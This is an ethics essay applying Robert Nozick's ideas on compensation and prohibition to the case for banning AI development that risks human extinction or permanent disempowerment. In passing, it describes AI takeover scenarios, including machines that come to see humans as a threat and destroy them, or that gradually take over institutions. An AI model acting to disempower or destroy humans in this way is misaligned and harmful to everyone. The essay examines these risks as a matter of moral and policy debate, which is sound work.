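# Harms that cannot be compensated and the case for prohibiting risky AI development

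## The question, and what rights, compensation and prohibition mean here

Law and everyday morality usually treat harm as something that money can put right. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's arm owes damages, and if the sum is large enough, the pedestrian ends up no worse off than before. This remedy requires a victim who survives to receive the money, and an act that killed everyone would leave no one to compensate.

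The American philosopher Robert Nozick touched on this difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered a rule that lets people do harmful acts so long as they pay their victims. He observed that the rule would in effect prohibit any act causing an injury for which nobody could pay, since no one could meet the condition. He set the problem aside as a hard one and went on to injuries that money can cover.

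One can build an argument about artificial intelligence from that remark. People may impose on others only harms they can compensate. Nobody can compensate for human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some AI development risks one or the other, so developers may not proceed with it, and other people may stop them. Each step has weak points. For instance, running a small risk of a harm may not count as doing the harm, and a payment made before the event might be able to replace one made after it.

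### Rights and totals

On a rights-based view of morality, individuals have claims that limit what others may do to them, even when exceeding those limits would produce more good overall. A right not to be struck, for example, is a duty on everyone else not to strike the person who holds it. Eric Mack, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, describes the rights Nozick defends as enforceable claims that people hold independently of any government or social contract. These rights are also negative, meaning that they forbid certain ways of treating people but do not, by themselves, oblige anyone to help. People can waive them, as two boxers waive their right not to be struck when they agree to a match.

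The main rival is the view that the right act is the one with the greatest total of benefits minus losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. Utilitarianism, which counts happiness, is its best-known form. Nozick's example of aircraft noise shows the difference. Suppose that a louder but cheaper aircraft saves a million passengers $100 each and takes $50,000 off the value of each of 200 houses near the airport. The gain is $100 million and the loss $10 million, so this view favours the louder aircraft whether or not the homeowners are compensated, because a payment from passengers to homeowners wouldn't change the total. Nozick also wants the benefits to exceed the losses, but he adds that the people who benefit should actually pay the homeowners.

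Nozick's reason is that people are separate. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person is hurt and benefits. When one person is harmed and another benefits, no one is in the patient's position, and Nozick thinks talk of the good of society hides this. Mack objects that a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to reduce net harm, whoever suffers it, without imagining society as one large person. The trip to the dentist is then the special case in which one person suffers all of it. Mack also thinks Nozick never gives a compelling argument for the step from "each person has a life of his own to lead" to "others must therefore keep off". An argument from uncompensable harm that starts with Nozick's rights has the same gap.

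Nozick treats rights as "side constraints", limits on what each agent may do, rather than as a goal of minimizing violations across society. If framing an innocent man would calm a mob that is about to kill several people, someone who wanted the fewest violations overall would frame him, but a side constraint forbids it. Nozick left open whether such constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". That omission matters more here than in his book because extinction is at issue.

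### Crossing, paying and forbidding

Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around that person. A **boundary crossing** is an act that intrudes on what the line protects (body, liberty, property) without the person's consent. Examples include breaking someone's arm, taking their car, or sending smoke into their lungs. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop is worse off, but the rival has not crossed a boundary. For Nozick, the question of a ban arises only once someone has crossed a boundary.

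**Full compensation** is a payment that leaves the victim no worse off, by the victim's own preferences, than if the act had not been done. For the pedestrian, this is the sum that would make them indifferent between an unbroken arm and a broken arm plus the money. Suppose the medical bill is $1,200 and the lost wages are $400. At $1,600 the pedestrian would still prefer the unbroken arm, because of the pain and the weeks in plaster. If they become indifferent at $2,000, that is full compensation, and a court award covering only the medical bill and lost wages would be $400 too low.

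Nozick adds the condition that the payment covers only what a reasonably prudent victim would have lost. A pedestrian who refuses to have the broken arm set cannot charge the driver for the crooked result. In a footnote, he also asks, without answering, whether the payment should make the victim indifferent at the time of the injury or at the time of payment. Old injuries hurt less, so measuring at the time of payment would reduce the compensation owed and encourage more boundary crossings.

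**Market compensation** is the price the victim would have agreed to in a negotiation beforehand. Suppose a builder wants to block a neighbour's driveway for a month. The neighbour would accept no less than $300, and the builder would pay up to $1,000 to avoid delay. Full compensation is $300. If the builder may simply block the driveway and pay that sum, he keeps the whole $700 gain. A real negotiation would probably settle on a price between $300 and $1,000, and Nozick thinks the only reliable way to find that price is to hold the negotiation. The gap between full and market compensation widens as the expected profit grows, so it is likely to be very wide for a technology from which developers expect enormous returns.

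Both notions assume that some sum would do. An **uncompensable harm** is one for which nobody can pay full compensation, whatever the reason.

When an act may or may not hurt someone, compensation can be paid before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a chemical plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100 chance each of a $2,000 injury. Under **payment afterwards**, the plant pays only those it injures, on average ten people and $20,000 in total. Under **payment in advance**, it pays everyone it puts at risk, before anyone knows who will be hurt. Paying each neighbour's expected loss of $20 also comes to $20,000, though people who dislike gambling would ask for more. Nozick points out that the neighbours can convert one scheme into the other. If all 1,000 put their $20 into a common pot, it will hold enough on average to compensate the ten victims in full, because most contributors will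 be unharmed.

In Nozick's usage, a system **prohibits** an act when it imposes a penalty for it on top of any compensation owed to the victim. If a driver who breaks someone's arm owes only $2,000 in compensation, the system has put a price on the act, but if the driver also faces a fine or prison, the system has prohibited it. Nozick offers this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition, since a state can also forbid an act without providing for its victims.

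Lawyers draw a closely related distinction between a "liability rule", which lets others decide what happens to something a person owns if they pay for the loss, and a "property rule", which requires the owner's consent. Mack reads Nozick's chapter on risk as presuming that rights by themselves give only the protection of a liability rule. Where payment is impossible or severely difficult, though, that protection becomes equivalent to a property rule's, and the act needs the victim's consent. On this reading, the argument about extinction depends on the impossibility of payment. Mack also notes that the reading fits badly with the rest of the book, where Nozick calls individuals inviolable and says that nobody may use them without their consent. If imposing a risk is itself a crossing, someone who takes that language literally can object to being put at risk because they did not consent,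 without any premise about compensation.

### Extinction, permanent disempowerment and AI

**Extinction** means the death of every human being, with no later generations. It would leave no one to receive compensation, no one to pay it, and no courts to enforce it.

**Permanent disempowerment** means that humans survive but lose, for good, the power to decide their own future. A tyranny that a later generation overthrows does not count, however terrible. Unlike after extinction, the victims would still exist to be compensated, and might even live in comfort, but nobody could force whoever or whatever held power to pay them. Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, described how this might come about in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*. In his slow version, people gradually hand over the work of offices, governments and universities to machines and lose the abilities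 they would need to take it back. In his fast version, the machines come to see humans as a threat and destroy them, which is extinction rather than disempowerment.

The question matters now because people who build and study AI raise these possibilities themselves. Experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, lists losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks. But Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Those who do take the danger seriously give widely different probabilities.

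### Wrongness, force and liability

People who argue about banning risky AI development often treat three questions as one: whether building the AI is wrong, whether anyone may stop it by force, and whether liability or insurance could make a ban unnecessary. A person can answer yes to any one of these and no to the others.

Whether building it is wrong depends on what developers owe to the people they put at risk. In the same essay, Amodei defends building on the grounds that holding back would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. That may be a strong case if we weigh only good and bad effects. It is much weaker on a side-constraint view, which holds that nobody may violate rights to prevent others from behaving worse. But if building AI carefully violates nobody's rights, the constraint does not apply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026)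 moves towards that possibility. Amodei argues there that how great the danger is depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, so "whether to build" is only part of the moral question.

Some legal writing uses the human right to life to reach a firmer answer. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that no aim, however legitimate, could justify AI development if it unintentionally led to humanity losing control and going extinct. That is hard to dispute for development that does end in extinction. But developers have to decide while extinction is only a risk, and the argument leaves open how to judge a developer who takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing it.

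An act can be wrong without others being entitled to use force against it. Breaking a promise to a friend may be wrong, yet few would want the police involved, and in Mack's account of Nozick, even showing that an act infringes a right does not settle that others may punish it. A society might also forbid an act that turns out to harm no one. Nozick imagines an epileptic who drives all his life and never hits anyone. A society might still forbid him to drive, since nobody can tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy will turn out harmless. When Nozick discusses people who take risks they could not afford to compensate for, he therefore asks both whether they violate anyone's rights and whether others may forbid or punish what they do. For AI, the second question raises issues that the first does not, such as who has the authority to impose a ban and how sure they must be of the danger.

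The question about liability and insurance is mostly about how institutions work, specifically whether developers would face the prospect of a large enough bill early enough to make them avoid the catastrophe. If they did, the risky conduct would become rare, but that would not show it was permissible. Force would also still be needed. As Nozick notes, a system that permits an act on condition of payment must still prohibit doing the act and refusing to pay. Someone has to be able to make an AI company pay, and nobody could do so after extinction or permanent disempowerment.

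## Nozick's rule for acts that might harm others

In chapter 4 of his book, Nozick asks when people may cross each other's boundaries, and he begins with two simple answers. One allows every crossing as long as the person who crosses compensates the victim, and the other forbids every crossing the victim did not agree to beforehand. He finds serious problems with both and never arrives at a complete rule between them. An argument for banning risky AI development needs a firmer rule, so part of that rule has to come from someone else.

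### Why not allow every crossing that someone pays for?

Nozick starts with a practical reason for penalties. If the law required only compensation, people would have a reason to cross boundaries in secret. Let p be the chance of being caught and G the gain from getting away with it. An offender who is caught has to return whatever is left of the gain, compensate the victim for the rest (C), endure an arrest and trial (D) and pay for the investigation (E). The expected cost is p × (C + D + E), which is unlikely to deter anyone when it is less than the expected gain, (1 − p) × G. Take a thief who would gain $1,000, has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, and would lose $2,000 if caught. His expected cost is $500 and his expected gain is $750, so he steals.

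This justifies punishing people who hide or refuse to pay, but not people who cross a boundary openly and then pay in full. Nozick asks whether anything justifies punishing them.

One of his reasons is how such a system divides the gains from a trade. In the blocked driveway case, the neighbour's lowest price was $300 and the builder's highest was $1,000. Nozick calls two such prices $m and $n, and any price between them leaves both people better off. He says that nobody has an acceptable theory of which price in the range is fair, but that nobody has given a reason why it should always be $m either. A system that allows crossings for full compensation always sets the price at $m, which is why the builder kept the whole gain.

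The system also distributes goods strangely. Suppose a woman owns a painting that she values at $500, and two collectors want it. The first takes it and pays her $500. The second then takes it from the first and has to pay what the first thinks it is worth, say $900. The first collector has made $400 by being quick, and Nozick asks why he should get anything. An owner who knows that collectors would pay $900 may also come to value her painting at $900, and then nobody can easily tell what sum would compensate her.

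Nozick argues in a footnote that full compensation can be unfair even when a harm is only a side effect, because people can price and sell a place to dump side effects. A factory that sends smoke over a village is using the village's air, and the villagers could have charged for it. If he is right, the fact that AI developers do not want the danger they create does not make full compensation good enough.

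In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, David Sobel (2012) calls the complaint about unfair division reasonable but easy to fix, because the person who crosses a boundary can pay somewhat more so that the victim shares the gain. This seems right. The complaint justifies higher compensation for crossing a boundary, but it supports a ban only to the extent that nobody can find the fair price without negotiating.

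Nozick's argument from fear is harder to answer by offering compensation. He imagines a man who hears that an acquaintance slipped in front of someone's house, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court. The man considers his acquaintance lucky because he thinks the money fully compensates for the injury. Then a stranger tells him that he might break the man's arm in the next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does. Nozick expects the man to spend the month in dread, listening for footsteps. If the stranger decides against it, the man gets nothing.

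A system that permitted assault if the attacker paid would put everyone in this man's position. An attacker could perhaps add something to the $2,000 for the fear his victim felt while waiting. But the victim feared assault in general, not this attacker, so it is unclear why this attacker should pay for that fear. And nobody would compensate the people who were afraid all year but never attacked. Nozick uses this to distinguish private wrongs from wrongs with a public side. If someone tells you that he may take your car next month and will compensate you fully for the car and the inconvenience, you will probably not be afraid. Taking the car is then a private wrong, and only the owner needs compensation. Assault frightens people even when they know they would be compensated, so the public has a legitimate interest in preventing it.

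Nozick considers several ways around this. Attackers might compensate their victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet, so that nobody else hears of the attack. But people would still know that the system allowed such attacks, and with every report suppressed they could not estimate their chances of being attacked. Or an attacker might announce his plans and pay everyone whom the announcement frightened. Almost nobody could afford that, and people would also have uncompensated worries about announcements they had missed. Because fear looks very different once it is over, it would also be almost impossible to work out afterwards what price people would have asked beforehand. Nozick concedes that the worry about missed announcements may be too faint to justify banning announcements.

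Nozick is also puzzled by this fear, since someone who knows he will end up no worse off by his own preferences seems to have nothing to be afraid of. The victim might suspect that the attacker will do more than break his arm. But Nozick thinks he would be afraid even if the arm were broken by a machine that could do nothing else, and even if he were paid $500 more than full compensation. Nozick's explanation is that people fear parts of a package regardless of how they judge the whole, so a person can want the deal and still dread the moment when the bone breaks.

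Nozick asks whether his argument is too utilitarian. The worry is fair, since the argument justifies punishing even an attacker who fully compensates the victim, because of what would happen if everyone were free to do the same. Nozick accepts this and says only that the implications deserve more study. He also admits that people who grew up amid frequent random assaults might learn to tolerate them. If so, fear would not be a very deep reason for the ban.

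Nozick adds, in a single sentence, that a system allowing boundary crossings for payment "embodies the use of persons as means". He doesn't develop the point, but his talk of side constraints suggests he meant that even if payment restores what the victim had, someone else still decided what would happen to the victim's body or property. In the same sentence he notes that people lose something when others may upset their plans at will, that some injuries may not be compensable, and that someone who crosses a boundary can't know in advance whether he will be able to pay the compensation.

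### Why not forbid every crossing without consent?

Nozick objects to the opposite extreme of always punishing people who cross a boundary without the owner's agreement, though these arguments may seem to support it. His first objection is that people can cross boundaries by accident, as when a driver skids on ice into a neighbour's fence. If the law punished such accidents, even careful people could not be sure of avoiding punishment, and Nozick thinks this would make people's lives much less secure. Many people would also think such punishment unfair.

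Deliberate acts raise a different difficulty, because it may be impossible to ask the people affected. Someone may know whom an act will affect but be unable to reach them in time, or may know that it will affect somebody but be unable to find out whom. In other cases asking is possible but extremely expensive. Nozick imagines a victim who has gone into a monastery for six months under a vow of silence, and a victim who could be identified only by surveying the whole population. He sees no good place to draw a line between impossible and very expensive, and wonders which would apply if asking used up the entire national income of the United States.

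Nozick supposes that we are tempted to allow acts like these because their benefits are great and they could cover their costs, including compensation. An economist might propose allowing any act that people do not fear whenever negotiating beforehand would cost even slightly more than compensating afterwards. Nozick thinks efficiency is not a good enough reason to cross people's boundaries for a marginal benefit. But he also says that allowing such acts only when the benefits are "great enough" helps little unless society has some way to decide when they are. He concludes that fear, the division of gains and the cost of negotiating narrow down which acts to allow, but do not settle the question in detail.

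A developer of dangerous AI could find surprising support in this part of the chapter. Nozick is most willing to do without consent when asking for it is hopeless and the gains are large. No company can negotiate with eight billion people, many of them small children, and developers expect enormous benefits. But Nozick accepts payment in place of consent, so a developer who relies on this argument has to be able to pay. Developing dangerous AI would also have to be a kind of act that people do not fear.

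### Three ways to treat a risky act

Many acts only might cross a boundary, and Nozick notes that this uncertainty can remove the fear. A person who would dread an injury that was sure to happen may feel nothing about a one-in-a-million chance of it. But such risks add up. A hundred factories might be frightening together even if each is too safe to frighten anyone. No single factory is responsible for the fear, and closing one would barely reduce it. Banning all hundred would be needlessly strict, because people could live with some of them. The same difficulty arises if several AI companies each impose a risk that looks tolerable alone.

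Someone therefore has to choose which risky acts to allow. Nozick says a society might decide that mining and railways are valuable enough to permit, yet forbid a person to play Russian roulette on strangers, even with a revolver that has so many chambers that the strangers are in no more danger than people who live near the railway. But he is describing a world with no central authority yet, where nobody has the standing to make that choice for everyone.

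A contemporary review of Nozick's book in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, suggested a case resembling AI. A man runs a machine on his own land. As far as anyone can tell, it probably won't blow up, but if it did, it would destroy the neighbourhood. Suppose the chance is 1 in 100 and an explosion would destroy 50 houses worth $200,000 each. Nozick lists three ways others might respond to such an act. They might forbid it and punish the owner for running the machine, even if he offers to pay for any damage and it never explodes. They might let him run it provided that he pays those it harms, in which case he would most likely pay nothing but could owe $10 million. Or they might let him run it provided that he pays everyone he puts at risk. If he paid each household its expected loss, he would owe $2,000 apiece, or $100,000 in all, whether or not the machine exploded.

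Nozick thinks paying everyone at risk is the fairest of these options when imposing the risk is itself plausibly a boundary crossing, perhaps because people know about the risk and are afraid. Workers already get something similar when they are paid more for dangerous jobs. But every driver, builder and cook puts other people at some small risk. Someone would have to measure and price each of these risks and collect the money, which Nozick thinks would be enormously expensive. Paying only those harmed is much cheaper to run.

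Nozick also considers a proposal from the legal philosopher Charles Fried that involves no payment. Fried suggests that people would agree to let each other impose the ordinary risks of death in daily life, such as those from driving, because each of them wants the same freedom. Nozick sees this as a somewhat unfair trade, because a child killed by a stranger's car has been exposed to everyone else's risks without ever imposing a comparable risk on them.

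Death is the hardest case for all of these schemes. Nozick says that if payment afterwards can't make up for it, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who runs the risk. He sketches a market in which people could sell the claim to compensation for their own deaths while they are still alive. But he doesn't choose among forbidding risky acts, paying those harmed and paying everyone at risk, and he has no principled way to say how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates a right. Even where one of the two payment schemes looks better than a ban, he thinks there is still a question about people who could not pay. He then turns to what society owes to those it forbids to act, the subject of his Principle of Compensation.

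### From a passing remark to a numbered argument

Nozick begins his discussion of fear with a remark about injuries for which nobody could pay. He writes that under a rule that allows harm only if it is paid for, "in effect they would be unallowed". His next sentence begins "Leaving that difficult issue aside".

Nozick commits himself to no more than that, which is less than the argument about AI needs. He is describing what would follow from a policy he goes on to criticize, and he is discussing injuries, not risks of injury. *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, by Toby Handfield, reads him as having two separate accounts of when people may forbid something, one for acts that violate rights and another for acts that merely risk violating them. The remark belongs to the first account, but building a dangerous AI system falls under the second unless the disaster is certain.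 When Nozick returns to risks of death, he suggests payment in advance, not a ban.

People who want to use the remark against AI development have to turn it into a general requirement and extend it to risks. Then they have to add claims about extinction and AI that Nozick never made. The result looks like this:

- **P1.** An act that may cross people's boundaries without their consent is permissible only if whoever does it fully compensates the victims or everyone at risk.
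- **P2.** Nobody can compensate for extinction or permanent disempowerment afterwards.
- **P3.** Building the most capable AI imposes a large enough risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- **P4.** Developers do not pay the people at risk in advance, and could not.
- **Conclusion.** So building the most capable AI is impermissible.
- **P5.** Other people may prohibit what is impermissible on this ground.
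- **Further conclusion.** So other people may prohibit building it.

P1 leaves developers two ways to act permissibly without consent. They can compensate people afterwards, which P2 rules out, or in advance, which P4 rules out. The argument needs P3 because P1 can't sensibly apply to every danger, however remote. Someone could accept the argument through its first conclusion and still deny P5.

The premises need different kinds of support. P3 and much of P4 depend on facts about AI and money. P2 depends on what compensation is. P1 and P5 are moral claims, and P1 is the one influenced by Nozick.

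### Does permission depend on payment?

The "only if" in P1 means that payment is necessary, not that it is enough. This matters because the best-known objections to Nozick are to the idea that payment is enough.

Sobel explains the appeal of that idea. Many libertarians hold that people own themselves, and that nobody may infringe this ownership even for a large benefit to others, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. Sobel imagines a pollutant that comes from driving, flying, mowing lawns and making toasters, and whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. Each speck lands on someone's body without permission, so each infringes that person's rights. If the size of the harm doesn't matter, justifying one person's itch should take as much social good as justifying the taking of someone's spare kidney. Most industry and transport would have to stop. On Sobel's reading,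 Nozick avoids this result by letting people cross boundaries if they compensate, a rule Sobel calls "cross and compensate".

If people may cross a boundary whenever they pay compensation, a rich man may break your arm whenever he is ready to pay, and it is hard to see what your right to your arm amounts to. Sobel says that such a boundary only marks a level of well-being or satisfaction below which others may not push a person, and that this gives up on self-ownership as libertarians have understood it. He quotes Eric Mack, who made a similar complaint in 1981 and concluded that Nozick had lost the idea of a right as a constraint.

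Sobel thinks that Mack goes a little too far, and I find his reason persuasive.

Cross and compensate still forbids trading one person off against others, so nobody may break one person's arm without compensation, even to prevent five other people's arms from being broken. The rule also explains why a stranger may push you out of the path of a bus without asking and without owing you anything, since you end up better off by your own preferences. Sobel also points out that the rule itself implies that a crossing must not take place if it would require impossible levels of compensation. So someone who accepts the rule in its simplest form should accept P1, at least for crossings that are certain.

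A defender of Nozick could reply that he never adopted the rule in that form. He says it would use people as means, and he ends by admitting that he has no precise principle. Sobel answers that Nozick's limits on the rule are poorly justified, and that Nozick would do better to accept the rule without limits or drop it. Dropping it would not help AI developers, because they would then need consent whether or not they could compensate people, which makes P2 and P4 unnecessary. But people who cause the itch would need consent too, so the argument would ban lawnmowers as well as AI.

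Rights theorists outside the libertarian tradition have also denied that payment can make a violation permissible. In *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds*, Simon Caney argues that human-made climate change violates rights to life, health and subsistence, which he treats as minimum standards that take priority over gains in general welfare. He holds that providing a benefit in return does not make it permissible to violate such a right. A summary of the essay written for students gives the example of breaking people's arms and then handing them a million dollars. Caney thinks wrongdoers still owe compensation if they fail to prevent the harm. He also objects to weighing risks by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, because the result is the same whether the people in danger are those who benefit or somebody else.

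Caney's position supports the conclusion about AI more directly than P1 does. If the danger from AI violates a right to life, the cost of stopping is irrelevant, just as it would be for a factory that makes its neighbours ill. His approach rules out much less than self-ownership does, since an annual itch would not threaten anyone's life, health or food. He therefore avoids Sobel's problem with trivial harms, though he would still need to say how small a risk to life must be before it no longer counts as a violation.

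The objections that do threaten P1 are cases where an act seems permissible even though nobody compensates the victim. Philosophers often discuss a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard and burns the furniture to stay alive. Most people think he may do this but owes the owner for the furniture. He could still break in if he were penniless, so his need, rather than the payment, justifies the act. Amodei defends building AI in a similar way, arguing that holding back would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. If his argument works, P1 needs an exception for emergencies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the hiker destroys only furniture. Few people would let him save himself by running a serious risk of killing the owner's whole family.

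Ordinary dangers are a bigger problem for P1. Every driver runs a small risk of killing someone, and no driver can compensate the dead. Read strictly, P1 seems to forbid driving unless drivers pay everyone in advance. Sobel suggests that defenders of self-ownership should make the social good needed to justify an infringement depend on the infringement's importance. On that view, a tiny risk could be permissible without any payment because the benefits are large, and P1 would be false as it stands.

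Fried's trade offers a narrower way out. Drivers may endanger each other without compensating each other because each gets the same freedom in return. One could therefore restrict P1 to risks that people do not impose on each other in this way. This would exempt driving but still cover AI, because a few companies expose everyone to the danger and almost nobody else can expose them to anything similar. The developers might reply that everyone will share the benefits of AI, but that is an offer of compensation, which has to be large enough and has to reach the people at risk.

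P1 also has a gap in how it treats risks that turn out to cause no harm. Suppose a company takes a 1 in 100 risk of human extinction and everyone survives. If P1 requires only that the company compensate its victims, the company has complied, because it has none. To forbid the act beforehand, P1 has to require that people be able to pay compensation before they take the risk. Nozick sees the appeal of this requirement, and asks why some people should bear the costs of other people's freedom. But he also thinks that a society that forbade every risk someone could not cover would not be very free. P1 is easier to defend if the requirement applies only to grave risks, which is enough for the argument about AI.

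P1's requirement of full compensation may be too strict, since courts rarely compensate people fully by the standard of their own preferences. Handfield discusses car insurance schemes in which drivers give up the right to sue and receive a standard payout instead. He tentatively suggests that a standard sum is fair when the right in question is easy to exchange for something equivalent. A court may make a debtor hand over $100,000 in banknotes, even if she is especially attached to them, but it would be unjust to make her work off the debt as a slave, because few things could replace her freedom of movement. If he is right, P1 could require less than full compensation for mostly financial losses, but not for the loss of life or self-government, which are very hard to replace.

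### A ban based on fear

The argument from fear does not depend on P2. Suppose P2 is false, and an AI system that permanently took power would treat people so generously that each of them, by their own preferences, was no worse off. A developer could then satisfy P1 by arranging for this in advance. Yet people might find the whole package acceptable and still dread humans losing control, just as the man in Nozick's story dreads the broken arm even though he knows the $2,000 would compensate him for it.

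If the takeover never came, there would be no victims to compensate, so everyone's fear would go uncompensated. In Nozick's example, only the people who escape assault go uncompensated for their fear. His reason for treating assault as a public wrong would therefore also apply to AI development, and could support a ban whether or not the harm from a takeover could be compensated.

The argument from fear has weaknesses. Nozick counts fear only where the feared act would cross someone's boundary, because otherwise a nervous majority could ban a new religion. An AI takeover would easily meet this condition. But people must actually be afraid, and he accepts that they may not be if the probability of harm is low. People who have never heard of the danger, or who think it is science fiction, are not afraid either. The argument also assumes that a duty to compensate would not deter enough people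 by itself. Finally, a ban may not make people feel safe. If one country stopped its developers while others carried on, its citizens might be almost as frightened as before.

Sobel asks whether it is rational to fear something that is certain to leave you no worse off. This is a good question about assault with guaranteed payment. It loses its force if P2 is true, because then nobody can guarantee compensation, and people who fear extinction or permanent disempowerment fear an uncompensated loss. The argument from fear is therefore stronger if P2 is true, although it does not depend on P2.

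A company could try to avoid prohibition by paying everyone it frightens, as Nozick's attacker does when he announces his plans. Paying $100 to each of eight billion people would cost $800 billion, and the company would have no way to tell who was really afraid. It would also have to pay again for the next system.

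## What makes a harm impossible to compensate

According to P2, nobody can compensate for extinction or permanent disempowerment afterwards. This needs an argument even for extinction, when nobody would be left to receive payment, because courts routinely award damages for fatal road accidents although the victims cannot collect them. P2 is even less obvious for disempowerment, because the victims would be alive and might even be rich.

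### Five conditions for compensation

Most of the conditions for compensation follow from the definition of full compensation. The victim must be alive to receive the payment, and someone must have enough money to make it. The payment must include a substitute, meaning something the victim would accept in place of what they lost. Measuring the loss requires a baseline, a reasonably clear idea of how the victim's life would otherwise have gone. Finally, someone must be able to enforce payment.

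The pedestrian's broken arm meets all five conditions. Other harms meet fewer of them.

| Harm | Surviving recipient | Payer able to pay | Acceptable substitute | Baseline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken arm | Yes | Usually, often through an insurer | Yes | Clear | Courts |
| One wrongful death | The family, but not the person killed | Usually | For lost income, but not for the life | Fairly clear | Courts, at the family's request |
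| Large nuclear accident | Most of the victims | Only with a government's help | For most property, but not for deaths and perhaps not for a home town | Unclear for illnesses that appear years later | Courts and governments, slowly |
| Extinction | Nobody | Nobody | None | Clear: people would have lived on | Nobody |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes, perhaps a very rich one | Disputed | Less and less clear over time | Nobody, by definition |

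Better institutions can repair some of these failures. Suppose a nuclear accident exposes 100,000 people to radiation and causes 500 cancers, in addition to the 25,000 that would have occurred anyway. Doctors cannot tell which of the 25,500 patients have cancer because of the accident, so no patient can show that it probably caused their illness, and a court that requires such proof would award nothing. If each extra cancer is a $1 million loss, the operator could instead pay $500 million into a fund that divides it equally among all the patients, about $19,600 each. The 500 victims would get far less than they lost, and the other patients would be compensated for cancers the accident did not cause, but the operator would pay the right total.

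Institutions can also find another payer when the person who caused the harm has no money. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman thinks that justice requires making good a wrongful loss but does not by itself settle who must do it. Gerald Gaus, in a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), replies that someone has to provide the money, and that taking it from innocent people creates a new injustice. When wrongdoers can't be matched with their victims, he would accept a common pool, paid into by everyone who drives dangerously, for example, including those lucky enough never to hit anyone. Such a pool needs contributors whom the disaster has spared. After a catastrophe that hurt most of the world, most people with money to contribute would be victims themselves, and the developers' own assets would cover very little of the loss.

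No fund or court can make compensation possible when the recipient is dead or when nothing would be an acceptable substitute. P2 therefore depends mainly on these two conditions and, for disempowerment, on enforcement.

### Replacing a loss or making up for it

In *Theories of compensation*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) rejects two ideas that might be used to defend P2: that life or freedom has infinite value, and that nobody can compare it with money. If something had infinite value, people would refuse to give up even a tiny amount of it for any gain in something else, and hardly anyone treats anything that way. The idea that some values cannot be compared makes hard choices look easy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between fighting with the French Resistance and staying with his elderly mother. If the two options could not be compared, the student might as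 well toss a coin.

Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. **Means-replacing compensation** gives people another way to pursue the goals they already had, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg or a paid reader for someone who has lost their sight. **Ends-displacing compensation** gives people something else to enjoy, so that they are as well off overall but in a different way. Goodin's example is sending a bereaved person on a Mediterranean cruise. Nozick's test for full compensation does not distinguish the two, since it requires only that victims be no worse off by their own preferences.

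Goodin points out that societies mostly compensate people by replacing the means they have lost. They give blind people talking books and audible street crossings. But a society that allows only one wife does not let a blind man marry two, even if that would make him happier. In the 1970s, Oxford researchers surveyed eighteen kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five offered anything for pain or lost faculties, and the sums were usually small.

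People's own choices show the same pattern. Goodin borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%. This suggests that avoiding the disease is worth $100,000 to her. An insurer offers her $20 of cover for each dollar of premium, so $100,000 of cover would cost another $5,000. Zeckhauser thinks it could be rational for her to buy only enough cover to pay the medical bills, because the money would not give her back her breast.

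Goodin accepts that people sell irreplaceable things, as painters sell their paintings. He objects to someone else forcing the exchange on them. When forced, ends-displacing compensation makes people replace goals they chose with others, which disrupts the course of their lives and overrides their choices. If someone sells your house without asking you, it is not enough for them to say that they got an excellent price and that you would have agreed. Goodin concludes that such compensation cannot make an otherwise wrongful policy legitimate. He still thinks victims should receive it, since it is better than nothing, and he allows that something other than compensation might justify the policy.

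By this standard, death is uncompensable and the loss of self-government probably is too, but so are many smaller harms. In the pedestrian's case, $400 of the $2,000 is for pain, and no payment can replace a month without pain. If P1 required means-replacing compensation for every harm, it would forbid almost any act that might hurt someone. A defender of P1 could reasonably apply the stricter standard only to losses that upset the main goals of a person's life.

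Even then, some people would refuse compensation for fairly ordinary losses. When a commission in Britain was choosing a site for a third London airport, it asked residents how much money would make up for having to move. Eight per cent said they would not move at any price. Goodin doubts that they would consider £5 million for a £5,000 house worse in every sense. He thinks they meant that no money could replace their friends and neighbours. He expects most policies to leave at least that many people with such losses, and says it may be right to go ahead anyway, as long as nobody claims that the losers have no grounds for complaint.

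Gaus doubts, for a different reason, that payment can always make up for a wrong. Suppose someone steals your old Ford Pinto and the next day gives you $100,000, enough to go to college. You are now better off by your own preferences, but Gaus thinks you still have a complaint, because the thief replaced your decision about your own car with hers, and payment does not restore moral equality between you. The hiker caught in the blizzard, however, has a justification that the cabin's owner could accept, so the two are moral equals again once he has paid for the furniture.

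Many philosophers agree with Gaus at least in part. According to Hayenhjelm's *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, the dominant view is that compensation cannot fully repair a moral harm without punishment or an apology. She examines whether a payment that expresses an apology could do more to repair the harm.

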